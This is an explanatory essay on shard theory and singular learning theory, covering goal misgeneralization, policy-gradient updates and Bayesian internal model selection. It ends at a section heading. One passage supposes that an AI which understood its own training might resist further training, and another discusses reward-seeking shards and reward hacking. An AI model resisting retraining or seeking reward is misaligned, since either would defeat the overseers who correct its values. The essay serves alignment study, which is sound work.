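# Shard theory and singular learning theory on how training history forms an AI's values

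## Why the training score does not settle what a system values

A machine-learning system's training score does not show what the system will pursue once its situation changes. Shard theory and singular learning theory both bear on this problem, as accounts of how training gives a system the dispositions that later guide its behaviour. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, traces an agent's values to the occasions on which it received reward. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics developed chiefly by Sumio Watanabe. Researchers including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland use it to study which internal structures a given body of training data will produce.

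### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random sample of the data, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that sample, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

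Reinforcement learning applies the same machinery to a system that acts. The network's weights now set a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action the system receives a reward, a number that the designers have arranged to be high when things go well. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

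A policy gradient method changes the weights so that actions followed by reward become more probable. Designers write the reward function but don't put a goal directly into the network, so any goal it ends up with must come from the many small changes to the weights.

Those changes leave organised structure in the network. A circuit, for example, is a group of units and weights that together do an identifiable job, such as working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) cite several findings of circuits in *You Are What You Eat*, though they expect the programs that networks learn to be messier than ordinary software, more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

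### One mouse, several policies

Training data underspecify a solution when different solutions fit the data equally well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in one particular corner.

In the simplest case, the cheese is in the corner of every training maze. One mouse has learned to go to the cheese and another has learned to go to the corner. Both can take the same steps and collect the same return, so the reward never favours one policy over the other. A third mouse, which runs for the corner but turns towards cheese once it gets close, also earns the full return. A million more training mazes with cheese in the corner would not distinguish the three. If the cheese is then moved to the middle of the maze, the first mouse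 eats it, the second runs skilfully to an empty corner, and the third turns towards the cheese only if its route passes nearby.

Including a few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not distinguish them either. Suppose the return always lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is out of its corner in one training maze in a thousand. The corner-seeking mouse then loses at most 0.001 in average return. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, corner-seeking is good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version: if the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no greater than the training process's tolerance, at least one policy that counts as good enough will pursue the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. They prove only that such a policy exists, and say they do not model how likely training is to find it.

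One proposed remedy is to have an adversary choose training mazes that maximise regret, which is the difference between the best achievable average return and the return the policy obtains. The adversary will move the cheese away from the corner for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. In the ideal case, this provably keeps the mouse from chasing corners at the expense of cheese. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. Designers must also be able to generate, before deployment, the situations that would reveal a wrong goal, and to reward the right behaviour in them.

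### Goal misgeneralization

The corner-seeking mouse is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A mouse that blundered into walls when the cheese moved would have shown a different failure, a loss of competence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formalized this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

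Langosco and colleagues' formal test compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward function and one in which it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation but the first explanation fits its path better. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, against 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting square changed. The test needs a list of candidate goals with prior probabilities, which they admit is hard to supply outside toy cases.

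Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters then placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner generally went to that corner even when the cheese was moved. In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training reward had not distinguished between colour and shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method.

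Other researchers have repeated the CoinRun result, and *CoinRun* (2023) includes a useful control. The standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A coin on the way to the exit is easy to hit by accident, and the small gap between the agents could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

The amount of varied data needed to correct the goal differs between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over only the last fifth of the level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region steadily larger. To their surprise, the agent kept using location as a guide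 until the region was quite large. Once the cheese moves about within a region, the data no longer support both policies equally but favour seeking the cheese, yet the agent still relied on location. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may win because its features are simpler for the network to learn, or because it gives more frequent guidance than the intended goal. Either explanation depends on the learner as well as the data.

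### What counts as a value, and what counts as a path

From here on, "value" means whatever inside a trained system steers its choices, including in situations outside its training. A system can have values in this sense without having feelings, a single overall goal, or any awareness of what it is pursuing.

This sense of "value" excludes what reinforcement-learning researchers call a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. In the CoinRun agent, a part called the critic made that estimate, and another part, the actor, chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a permeable wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The critic's estimate was not steering the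 agent at that moment, so it was not a value in this sense. The experiment also shows how little behaviour in training reveals, since "go right" and "go to the wall" had looked the same until the researchers made the wall permeable.

If the data do not determine an agent's values, the course of training might. Path dependence means that the final system depends on the order or accidents of training as well as on the total data. If order matters, a mouse trained on a thousand mazes with the cheese in the corner and then a thousand with the cheese scattered about may end up wanting something different from its twin, trained on the same mazes in reverse order. Random accidents, above all the starting weights, could also lead mice to different values even if they get the same mazes in the same order.

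A training process could have either sensitivity without the other. For example, every starting point might lead to the same result under one order of lessons, while a different order led to a different result. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the accidental choices in a training run. That is evidence against the second kind of path dependence in their tasks. It is almost no evidence about the first, because a new seed at most reshuffles the lessons and never puts all the corner mazes first.

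*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes how much separate training runs differ from how well a half-trained network predicts the finished one. It leaves open whether the two go together. It also explains why path dependence matters. When it is low, one can reason about the outcome of training from the kinds of solutions training generally favors, without following how training unfolds, but when it is high, one has to follow what the network learned first and what that made easier or harder to learn later.

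### Where the two theories come from

Shard theory began as an account of people. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts on LessWrong, opens by claiming that humans offer much unused evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the central idea that values are influences on decisions that past reward has built up and that become active in particular contexts. For example, the pleasure of a friend's smile makes a person likelier to seek that friend out again. Pope told AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's interview podcast on AI safety, that nobody can write out human values in full, so he would rather reproduce the process that forms them. He compared this to copying a painting by painting it again. A photograph matches the colours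 better, but a second painting might also match the texture of the brushwork, which the photographer never thought to record.

The case for applying shard theory to machines as well as people depends on a similarity Pope sees between brains and deep learning. He holds that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct that learning. *Shard Theory: An Overview* accordingly describes the programme as one about reinforcement learners in general, and aims to explain how the pattern of rewards relates to the values that result. The comparison relies on uncertain assumptions about neuroscience as much as about AI. It also fits the maze and coin agents less closely, because they learned from reward alone, with no earlier phase of prediction.

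Singular learning theory began as a theory of Bayesian statistics, in which a learner spreads probability over all possible weights and revises it as data come in. Watanabe and his collaborators developed it over some two decades. "Singular" refers to models in which different weights can produce exactly the same function. In many neural networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Much of classical statistics assumes that this never happens. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, recalls that Alexander Oldenziel wrote to ask him how the theory might apply to alignment. Murfet first replied that he did not think it was useful. He changed his mind, and by the middle of 2023 he had the outline of a research programme, which Oldenziel, Hoogland and others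 then developed.

These later authors connect the theory with values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that structure in the data determines structure inside the network, which in turn determines behaviour in new situations, so two networks with equal training scores can behave differently in those situations. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes data as what controls a system's values. Two gaps separate these claims from Watanabe's theorems. First, the theorems concern an ideal Bayesian learner, while real networks learn by SGD. Murfet says that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification; he and his colleagues treat it as a guess and test the results. Second, the theory long dealt with fixed bodies of data, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*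 (2026) has since extended the mathematics to reinforcement learning and linked it to goal misgeneralization.

The two programmes are not declared opponents, and Filan first heard of singular learning theory from several people, including Pope. Their writings suggest that they are also different kinds of theory. Shard theory describes what an agent's values are made of and how reward builds them. The theorems of singular learning theory do not involve values. They predict which of several solutions an ideal learner will favour, whatever those solutions contain. A shard theorist could explain the corner-seeking mouse by the corner-directed habits that were active whenever the cheese arrived. A singular learning theorist could add that "go to the corner" may be a simpler solution than "find the cheese". Both explanations could be true, so treating them as rivals requires finding a training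 history from which they predict different outcomes.

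## Shard theory: reward strengthens the computations that led to it

Pope and Turner define a value broadly, as a context-dependent influence on decisions. Caring about a sibling counts, and so does a weakness for doughnuts. Because few people would call the second a value, Pope and Turner prefer to call it a doughnut shard.

The central post of the *Shard Theory* series defines a shard as a set of computations that become active in certain contexts and were strengthened by similar rewards in the past. A subshard is one part of a shard, sometimes as small as a single reflex. A computation's context is the inputs it receives, many of which come from elsewhere in the brain. Thinking of a friend can therefore activate a shard, though seeing him will usually activate it more strongly. Turner took the word from the phrase "shard of desire", used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

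### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that genes set the broad layout of the cortex but leave its local wiring mostly random, so a baby has to learn nearly everything the cortex will later do. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, estimates that more than 90% of the brain learns in this way, with exceptions that include the brainstem. He means that the cortex's signals at first help the organism no more often than chance would. Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis, and Pope and Turner draw a strong inference from it, that the fear of death and most other values must be learned. They argue that a person's concept of death forms at no predictable place in the cortex, so genes cannot specify the wiring that would connect it to fear.

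They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense or think next, down to whether a single visual neuron will detect an edge, and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. This is self-supervised learning, which needs no teacher because the brain can check each prediction against what happens next. Through it, the brain builds a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what follows from what.

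The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes do specify some simple reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. When one of these circuits fires, it strengthens the thoughts and routines that led up to the reward, making them more likely in similar contexts. Credit assignment, the process that selects which computations to strengthen, is probably crude in a baby. David Udell, in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, suggests it might strengthen whatever has been running for the last 30 seconds, except what was already running before that.

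Under this rule, reward would also strengthen behaviour that did not cause it. If a baby happens to kick just before a lollipop reaches his tongue, the reward strengthens kicking too. But kicking rarely leads to lollipops, so later rewards do not strengthen it further, whereas they do strengthen reaching for bright red discs, which does lead to lollipops. Udell concludes that a young learner will come to value every recognisable sign of reward that regularly leads it to more reward, so he expects it to form many overlapping values rather than a single one.

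Behaviour genetics challenges the assumption of random wiring. Twin studies find that many traits are partly heritable, including political attitudes, and critics infer that genes do much more to form values than Pope and Turner allow. Turner answers that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, although evolution had little reason to build mathematics into the brain. Genes could change how quickly a region of cortex learns, or the statistical pattern of its starting connections, and so make some values more likely without encoding them. They could also change the reward circuits. These possibilities reconcile heritability with learning from scratch, but they also mean that a finding of high heritability can hardly count against the theory.

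Two other observations are harder for the theory to explain. Hormonal changes during pregnancy prepare a first-time mother to care for her young at once. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of intensely salty water. Turner conceded that a theory based only on prediction and reinforcement "loses points" on both, unless he had missed some of its implications.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They suppose that her genes supply a circuit that gives reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. When she picks up a pouch within easy reach and sips from it, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that produced her movement. At this stage she has only a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch in the centre of her visual field, so a pouch behind her back has no effect on her.

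Meanwhile, she is forming a rough model of the room through prediction. One day the model includes a juice pouch that is within reach but behind her, out of sight. She happens to turn around, sees it, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward now strengthens both the grab and the tendency to turn when she believes there is juice behind her. After many repetitions, she turns because she believes the juice is there. The shard, which used to respond only to the sight of juice, is now attached to a concept in her world model.

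Planning develops through the same process. By learning to predict what it will see, the baby has already learned which sights follow which movements. Some computations trigger a movement whenever the baby predicts that the movement will bring juice into view. These computations often lead to reward, so they are strengthened too. Enough of them together form a crude planner.

By now other rewards have built other shards, such as one for the company of friendly adults. A baby who turned towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so reward favours computations that settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this settling as bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan when it fires in a way that used to make juice-getting plans more likely, and it may also bid against plans without juice. The computations that gain strength are the ones that recognise,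 predict and reach for juice, because those were running when the reward came. (This is the basis of their claim that trained agents do not, as a rule, seek reward itself.)

Bidding is a metaphor, and Pope and Turner do not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids. Something like bidding does occur in animals. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. In a lamprey, one brain region signals for fleeing while another signals for mating. The basal ganglia inhibit all these actions and release the one with the strongest signal.

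Pope and Turner think that shards vary a good deal in sophistication, but that most are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. They deny that shards are little people in the head, though the metaphor can suggest it. Turner also guesses that even the most advanced shards have no private world model. Udell leaves this open. If shards share the circuits that recognise things, they all use one world model; otherwise, a shard may divide up the world in its own way. He also models large, intelligent shards as parties to a negotiation, which a shard as simple as a thermostat could not be. Whether shards can negotiate therefore depends on how sophisticated they become, which neither account settles.

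Shard theory fits well with the fact that some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so as not to be tempted. Someone who weighed sweetness against health by a single fixed formula would either buy sweets or not, and would have no reason to avoid the aisle. On Pope and Turner's account, the sight of sweets is the strongest trigger for the sweet shard, and other shards that can plan ahead steer the person away from it.

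Critics with a background in psychology object that this account leaves out the top-down part of human learning. For example, a man on a diet reaches for juice, remembers the diet and takes water instead. Then he recalls hearing that diets are bad for mental health and chooses the juice after all. Neither thought had to come from a reward involving juice, since people also learn a lot by being told things and by imitating others. Conditioning can also work without concepts. Someone may reach for a juice box without having formed any view about juice boxes.

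Pope and Turner say that their account omits moral reflection, imitation and culture. When a reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy, Turner replied that he did not know. He speculated that imitation might first introduce the jealous response, which reward could then strengthen. If so, reward selects among candidate values that have another source, and a theory of values would also need to explain where those candidates come from. This gap matters for people and for language models, which learn from human writing, but much less for a maze agent that has learned only by reward.

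### The policy gradient as a counterpart

Maze agents also allow a more exact statement of the idea. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines it has for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. Turner added a note in 2023 to limit the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as the standard algorithms PPO and REINFORCE, which change a policy directly without planning through an explicit model. The basic formula for these methods is:

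∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and J(θ) for the average return. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to aₜ, the action the agent took at step t in situation sₜ. R is the return from the whole run, and E is the average over runs that the policy produces. ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. For every action the agent took, the formula takes the change of weights that would make the action more probable, scales it by the return, and averages the results.

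A mouse with only two weights is enough to show one update. It stands at a fork, and the probability that it goes left is

P(left) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The corner weight is w₁ and the cheese weight is w₂. The input x₁ is 1 if the corner is to the left and −1 if it is to the right, and x₂ works the same way for the cheese. Both weights start at 0, so P(left) is 0.5.

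In training, the corner and the cheese are both on the left. The mouse happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. For this policy, the formula changes each weight by the learning rate (the size of the step) times the reward times 1 − P(left) times the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is

0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

Each weight rises by 0.05, and P(left) rises to about 0.525. If the cheese is now on the right and the corner is still on the left, the two weights cancel, and the mouse goes each way half the time. If further training of the same kind raises both weights to 2, the mouse goes left 98% of the time when the corner and cheese are both on the left, but still chooses at random when they are on opposite sides.

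Earlier experience can break the tie. Suppose it has left the mouse with a corner weight of 1 and a cheese weight of 0. Each later reward in mazes where the cheese is in the corner adds the same amount to both weights, so the corner weight stays 1 higher. If the cheese is then placed elsewhere, the mouse will choose the corner about 73% of the time, however long it trained in those mazes.

Large networks contain many features that predict the right answer, and training has to connect some of them to the output. On AXRP, Pope described language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models already had an internal representation of implication, but fine-tuning often connected the answer to something shallower, such as how many words the sentences shared. Those models scored perfectly on the training data but failed on new kinds of sentence pairs. Which feature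 a model used depended on the fine-tuning data.

Pope takes this as a sign that networks contain many partly independent routes to an answer. He also cites experiments in which swapping neighbouring middle layers of a network did surprisingly little damage. Both findings are consistent with many parallel influences, though neither experiment tested for shards.

The policy gradient is only a counterpart to the theory and does not define a shard. The formula assigns a change to every weight but does not group the weights into shards. In the mouse example, the same rewards strengthened the corner weight and the cheese weight, so by Pope and Turner's wording the two might belong to one shard. But once the cheese moves, the two weights push the mouse in opposite directions, so it seems more natural to count them as two shards.

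Since 2022, critics have asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether the set changes during training, and how anyone would identify a shard in a network. Pope and Turner's post gives no procedure for identifying one. Turner and his colleagues later searched a maze-solving network for examples of goal-directed influences, but this work did not settle the general definition of a shard.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry under the original post. He compared the theory with the Go program AlphaGo, where one part of the network suggests moves and another, the value network (V), judges positions. To him, shard theory seemed to replace the value network with a bunch of shards. But a value network would learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway, so he could not see what the theory predicted beyond "V is a neural network". Others said that machine-learning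 researchers already tend to think of networks as bundles of rules of thumb. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* likens the programme to a reinvention of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained actions by past conditioning, "except this time programming agents for which it is true".

Pope and Turner do argue that the theory rules something out, using an invented claim that tall sunflowers make people timid and easier to sell things to. No plausible history of reward would link sunflowers with timidity, so the theory predicts that no such shard exists. This does not answer Roger, because any theory that says values come from reward would reject the sunflower claim for the same reason.

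Shard theory could be distinctive in claiming that a trained agent contains several separable influences, each strongest in situations like those where reward built it. A network that learns from reward could instead end up with one goal that it pursues equally in every situation. Turner has since said that he burned out before getting past the theory's introductory material. He was discouraged by readers who told him that everyone already knew it, and he had not yet confirmed even some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

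### How early values shape later ones

Because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, they also affect which of its computations the next reward strengthens. A baby who already likes juice finds more juice, which strengthens the juice shard. The policy gradient has the same dependence because its average, E, covers only the runs that the current policy produces.

Agents that can plan may deliberately avoid rewards that would strengthen values they don't want. Udell imagines a student with an offer from a prestigious law school. The money would serve many of her goals, but she dislikes a selfish streak in herself and expects corporate law to feed it. She turns the offer down while her other values are still strong enough to override the selfish one. Udell similarly argues that most people avoid heroin, even though they know how rewarding it is, because they foresee that it would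 create a craving that serves none of their present values. An AI that formed values like these and understood its own training might resist further training for similar reasons.

A person whose shards conflict may want some of them gone rather than resist the change. Turner and Pope point out that many people with a fear of spiders would gladly lose it. A shard can influence a person's decisions even if their other values don't support it.

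Pope described on AXRP in 2023 how he had informally tested the idea by questioning language models. In one question, an AI is considering experimental brain surgery on a patient and simulates the result first. The simulated patient says that he would never have agreed beforehand but is now delighted, and urges the AI to operate on the real patient. Two early OpenAI models accepted this endorsement, while GPT-4 identified the extreme change in preferences as a cause for concern. Pope saw real progress from one model to the next. However, he tested only what the models said about an imaginary case, and a model could reason well about value change without having stable values of its own.

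If only some shards can plan, those shards have an advantage because they can steer away from situations that would activate competing shards, and a shard that is seldom active gets little reinforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that each shard's share of control is proportional to e raised to the power of its strength. A shard whose strength stays constant while others keep growing will end up with a share close to zero. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later assessment on LessWrong, asks whether the theory then describes only an intermediate stage, before a few planning shards take control. It concludes that shard theory "isn't wrong but it's incomplete in some really important ways".

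Udell argues that if shards negotiated perfectly at that later stage, the whole agent would behave roughly as though it were maximising a single utility function (a ranking of all possible outcomes), with each shard contributing one term. When they negotiate badly, the agent behaves more like a drinker who carefully avoids the bar for weeks and then goes on a binge. He explains moral philosophy as shards looking for one rule that satisfies each of them in the situations it cares about, which leaves open what the rule requires in other situations.

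Pope is more doubtful about utility functions. He told AXRP that one extracted from a human brain would be enormously complicated, and that he thinks of human values more as negotiated coalitions. He also described a mathematical technique that rewrites a neural network as a system minimising an "energy function". The rewritten system behaves identically, but we can learn no more about the network's preferences from its energy function than from the original weights. This is a good argument against inferring a system's goals from a function just because it reproduces the system's behaviour, but it does not conflict with Udell's claim about how well-negotiated behaviour would look from outside.

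Neither of them has a full account of how people learn from mistakes. A person may realise years later, without any new punishment, that a past action was wrong, and behave differently from then on. The reward circuits beneath the cortex are too simple to have contributed to this realisation. Udell guesses that shards gradually gain control over which memories and thoughts the brain keeps learning from, but he admits that this doesn't fully explain the improvement.

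Pope rejects a common reading among critics, that shard theory makes an AI's values depend on every accident of training. In a written addition to his AXRP interview, he says that deep learning is not very "order dependent" and cites a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned images in much the same order. The study supports his view that a small change in architecture will not undo what training has achieved. It does not test the effect of presenting the same data in a different order, and classifiers do not influence their own training data as agents do.

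### Whether a designer could build a chosen value

Proponents of shard theory hope that designers could learn which rewards produce which values and then choose rewards accordingly. In a 2022 post in the *Shard Theory* series, Turner worked through a deliberately simple case, an AI that cares about diamonds. The designers first make sure that the system's world model has a concept of diamonds. Then they reward the system for getting diamonds in many different situations, so that a diamond shard forms early and later steers the system's development.

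Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence, because a robot trained only on diamonds has little occasion to learn to think. Shard theory's own mechanism strengthens the objection. Training broad enough to produce general intelligence has to reward success at many other things, and by Pope and Turner's account those rewards would build other values. Soares also thinks the particular shards the theorists want are unnatural for training to produce, and he thinks the same of niceness.

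Pope and Udell have a lower standard for success. Udell expects a trained agent to have many alien values whatever its designers do, but argues that a few human values could still bargain for a share of the outcome. Pope told AXRP that designers need not reproduce human values in full. He said the main thing is for an AI to want to keep being good, which he thinks is much simpler to learn than how to be good in every circumstance. Both replies assume that the desired shard forms and survives as the others grow, and Soares disputes at least the first assumption.

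Turner revised part of this view in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He says that in 2022 he was most comfortable thinking about a robot that learns by reinforcement, and had not fully understood that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement begins. This weakens Soares's objection, since a model that has learned to predict human writing can reason before anyone rewards it for diamonds. It also removes one of Turner's earlier reasons for reassurance, because such a model already has the concept of reward, and reinforcement could strengthen a shard that seeks it. Turner now considers that outcome more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

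## Singular learning theory: data decide which solutions are favoured

Soares doubted that training would naturally produce the shards that Turner wants. Judging such an objection requires a theory of which solutions training tends to reach. Singular learning theory provides one for an ideal Bayesian learner. The probability that this learner assigns to a solution depends on the solution's accuracy, the amount of data, and how many slightly different weight settings do almost as well.

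### From single weight settings to regions

The Bayesian learner's starting distribution over the possible settings w of the weights is its prior, φ(w). The distribution it holds after seeing the data is the posterior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the loss on n samples as

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct output yᵢ for the input xᵢ. (All logarithms here are natural.) If the samples are independent, the probability of all n outputs together is the product of the separate probabilities, which equals exp(−nLₙ(w)). Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior:

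posterior probability of w ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w).

Because n multiplies the loss, a small difference in loss matters more as the number of samples grows. If two settings have equal prior probability and losses that differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss is 2.7 times as probable as the other after 100 samples and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000.

Weights vary continuously, so a single setting has no probability of its own, and we have to compare regions of settings instead. A large region of slightly less accurate settings can hold more of the total probability than a tiny region of more accurate ones, so the most accurate solution does not always win. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the regions where the posterior concentrates "internal models", and treats Bayesian learning as selecting between them as n grows.

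### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different functions and every small change to the weights has a measurable effect on the predictions. A straight-line model is regular, because any change to the slope or the intercept gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks fail both. One reason is that you can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing what the network does. This freedom exists almost everywhere among the possible weights, and Murfet told AXRP that it would be a boring technicality if it were the only one. He is more interested in freedoms that some solutions have and others lack. For example, if all the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any values without affecting the network's output. A network that solves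 its task with half its units can leave the other half idle in this way, which gives it much more freedom than a network that needs every unit.

These differences change how a Bayesian learner behaves. In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior forms a bell-shaped peak around the best weights, and more data only narrow it. In a singular model, the posterior can stay in one region for a long time and then jump to another, where the network solves the problem differently.

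### Complexity as shrinking volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room there is around a solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within some small tolerance ε of the solution's own loss, and call their volume V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (At some singular points there is also a factor that depends on log ε.) A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of nearly perfect settings remain even when the tolerance is very strict.

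Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within the tolerance ε form a disc with area πε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter cuts the first area to a sixteenth but the second only to about half. The LLC can also be interpreted as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the remaining error is halved.

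On the AXRP podcast, Murfet gave a rule for the simplest cases. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. With ten weights and ten squares, the LLC is 5. With ten weights and only eight squares, two weights can vary without changing the loss, and the LLC is 4. Twice the LLC is therefore something like the number of weights the solution really uses, though in neural networks it need not be a whole number.

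In a regular model with d weights, the LLC is d/2 at every solution, whatever the data, so complexity gives no reason to favour one solution over another. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) contrasts this with singular models, where each solution can have its own LLC and even a small change in the data distribution can alter the landscape drastically. The data therefore affect a solution's chances by setting both its loss and how much room there is around it.

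Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by repeatedly disturbing the trained weights slightly, with a pull back towards their starting values to keep them close. They then multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n, so the estimate is low if the loss hardly rises. They checked the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, whose true values were already known.

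### How accuracy trades against complexity

The volume rule leads to the central formula by a short argument. With n samples, a difference in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly affects the posterior, because exp(−n × 1/n) is only a factor of e. The settings that count around a solution are therefore roughly those within 1/n of its loss. By the volume rule they occupy a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about exp(−nL), where L is the solution's loss. Multiplying the two gives the region's total weight, and the negative logarithm of that weight is the region's free energy:

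F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved a rigorous version of the free energy formula, in which the omitted terms grow no faster than log log n. For regular models the second term becomes (d/2) log n, a standard result in statistics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains this standard version as a penalty of (1/2) log n for each parameter. In a singular model, the penalty is smaller for a solution with free weights.

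Subtracting one free energy from another gives the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one region is than the other. For a simple solution S and a complex solution C,

log-odds for S over C ≈ (λ_C − λ_S) log n − n(L_S − L_C).

This trade-off is called internal model selection. Suppose S has 0.01 more loss per sample and an LLC lower by 20. The log-odds in favour of S are then 20 log n − 0.01n.

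| Samples (n) | Advantage from simplicity | Cost of extra loss | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 152 | 20 | +132 |
| 5,000 | 170 | 50 | +120 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 40,000 | 212 | 400 | −188 |

The two solutions are equally probable when n/log n reaches 20/0.01 = 2,000, at about 19,800 samples. At 5,000 samples the simple solution is more probable by a factor of e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵², even though each sample counts slightly against it on average. At 40,000 samples the other solution is more probable by an even larger factor.

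The reversal is also quick. Between about 19,250 and 20,300 samples, the simple region's share of the probability (ignoring any other regions) drops from over 99% to under 1%. This is a Bayesian phase transition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls it "Type-A" because loss falls while complexity rises. In a "Type-B" transition, the two solutions have equal loss, and the LLC falls while the smaller terms of the formula rise.

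The crossing point is only approximate, because the calculation assumes that the smaller terms cancel. If they favoured the complex solution by 10, the crossing would come about 1,100 samples earlier. The size of the loss gap matters much more. If the cases that distinguish the solutions became ten times rarer, reducing the gap to 0.001 while the LLCs stayed the same, the crossing point would move to about 248,000 samples.

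If the data contain no cases that distinguish the two solutions, their losses are equal and the log-odds are 20 log n. *Patterning* (2026) states the general rule that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. More data of the same kind strengthen this preference, whichever solution the designers intended.

### A simple wrong solution can beat a complex right one

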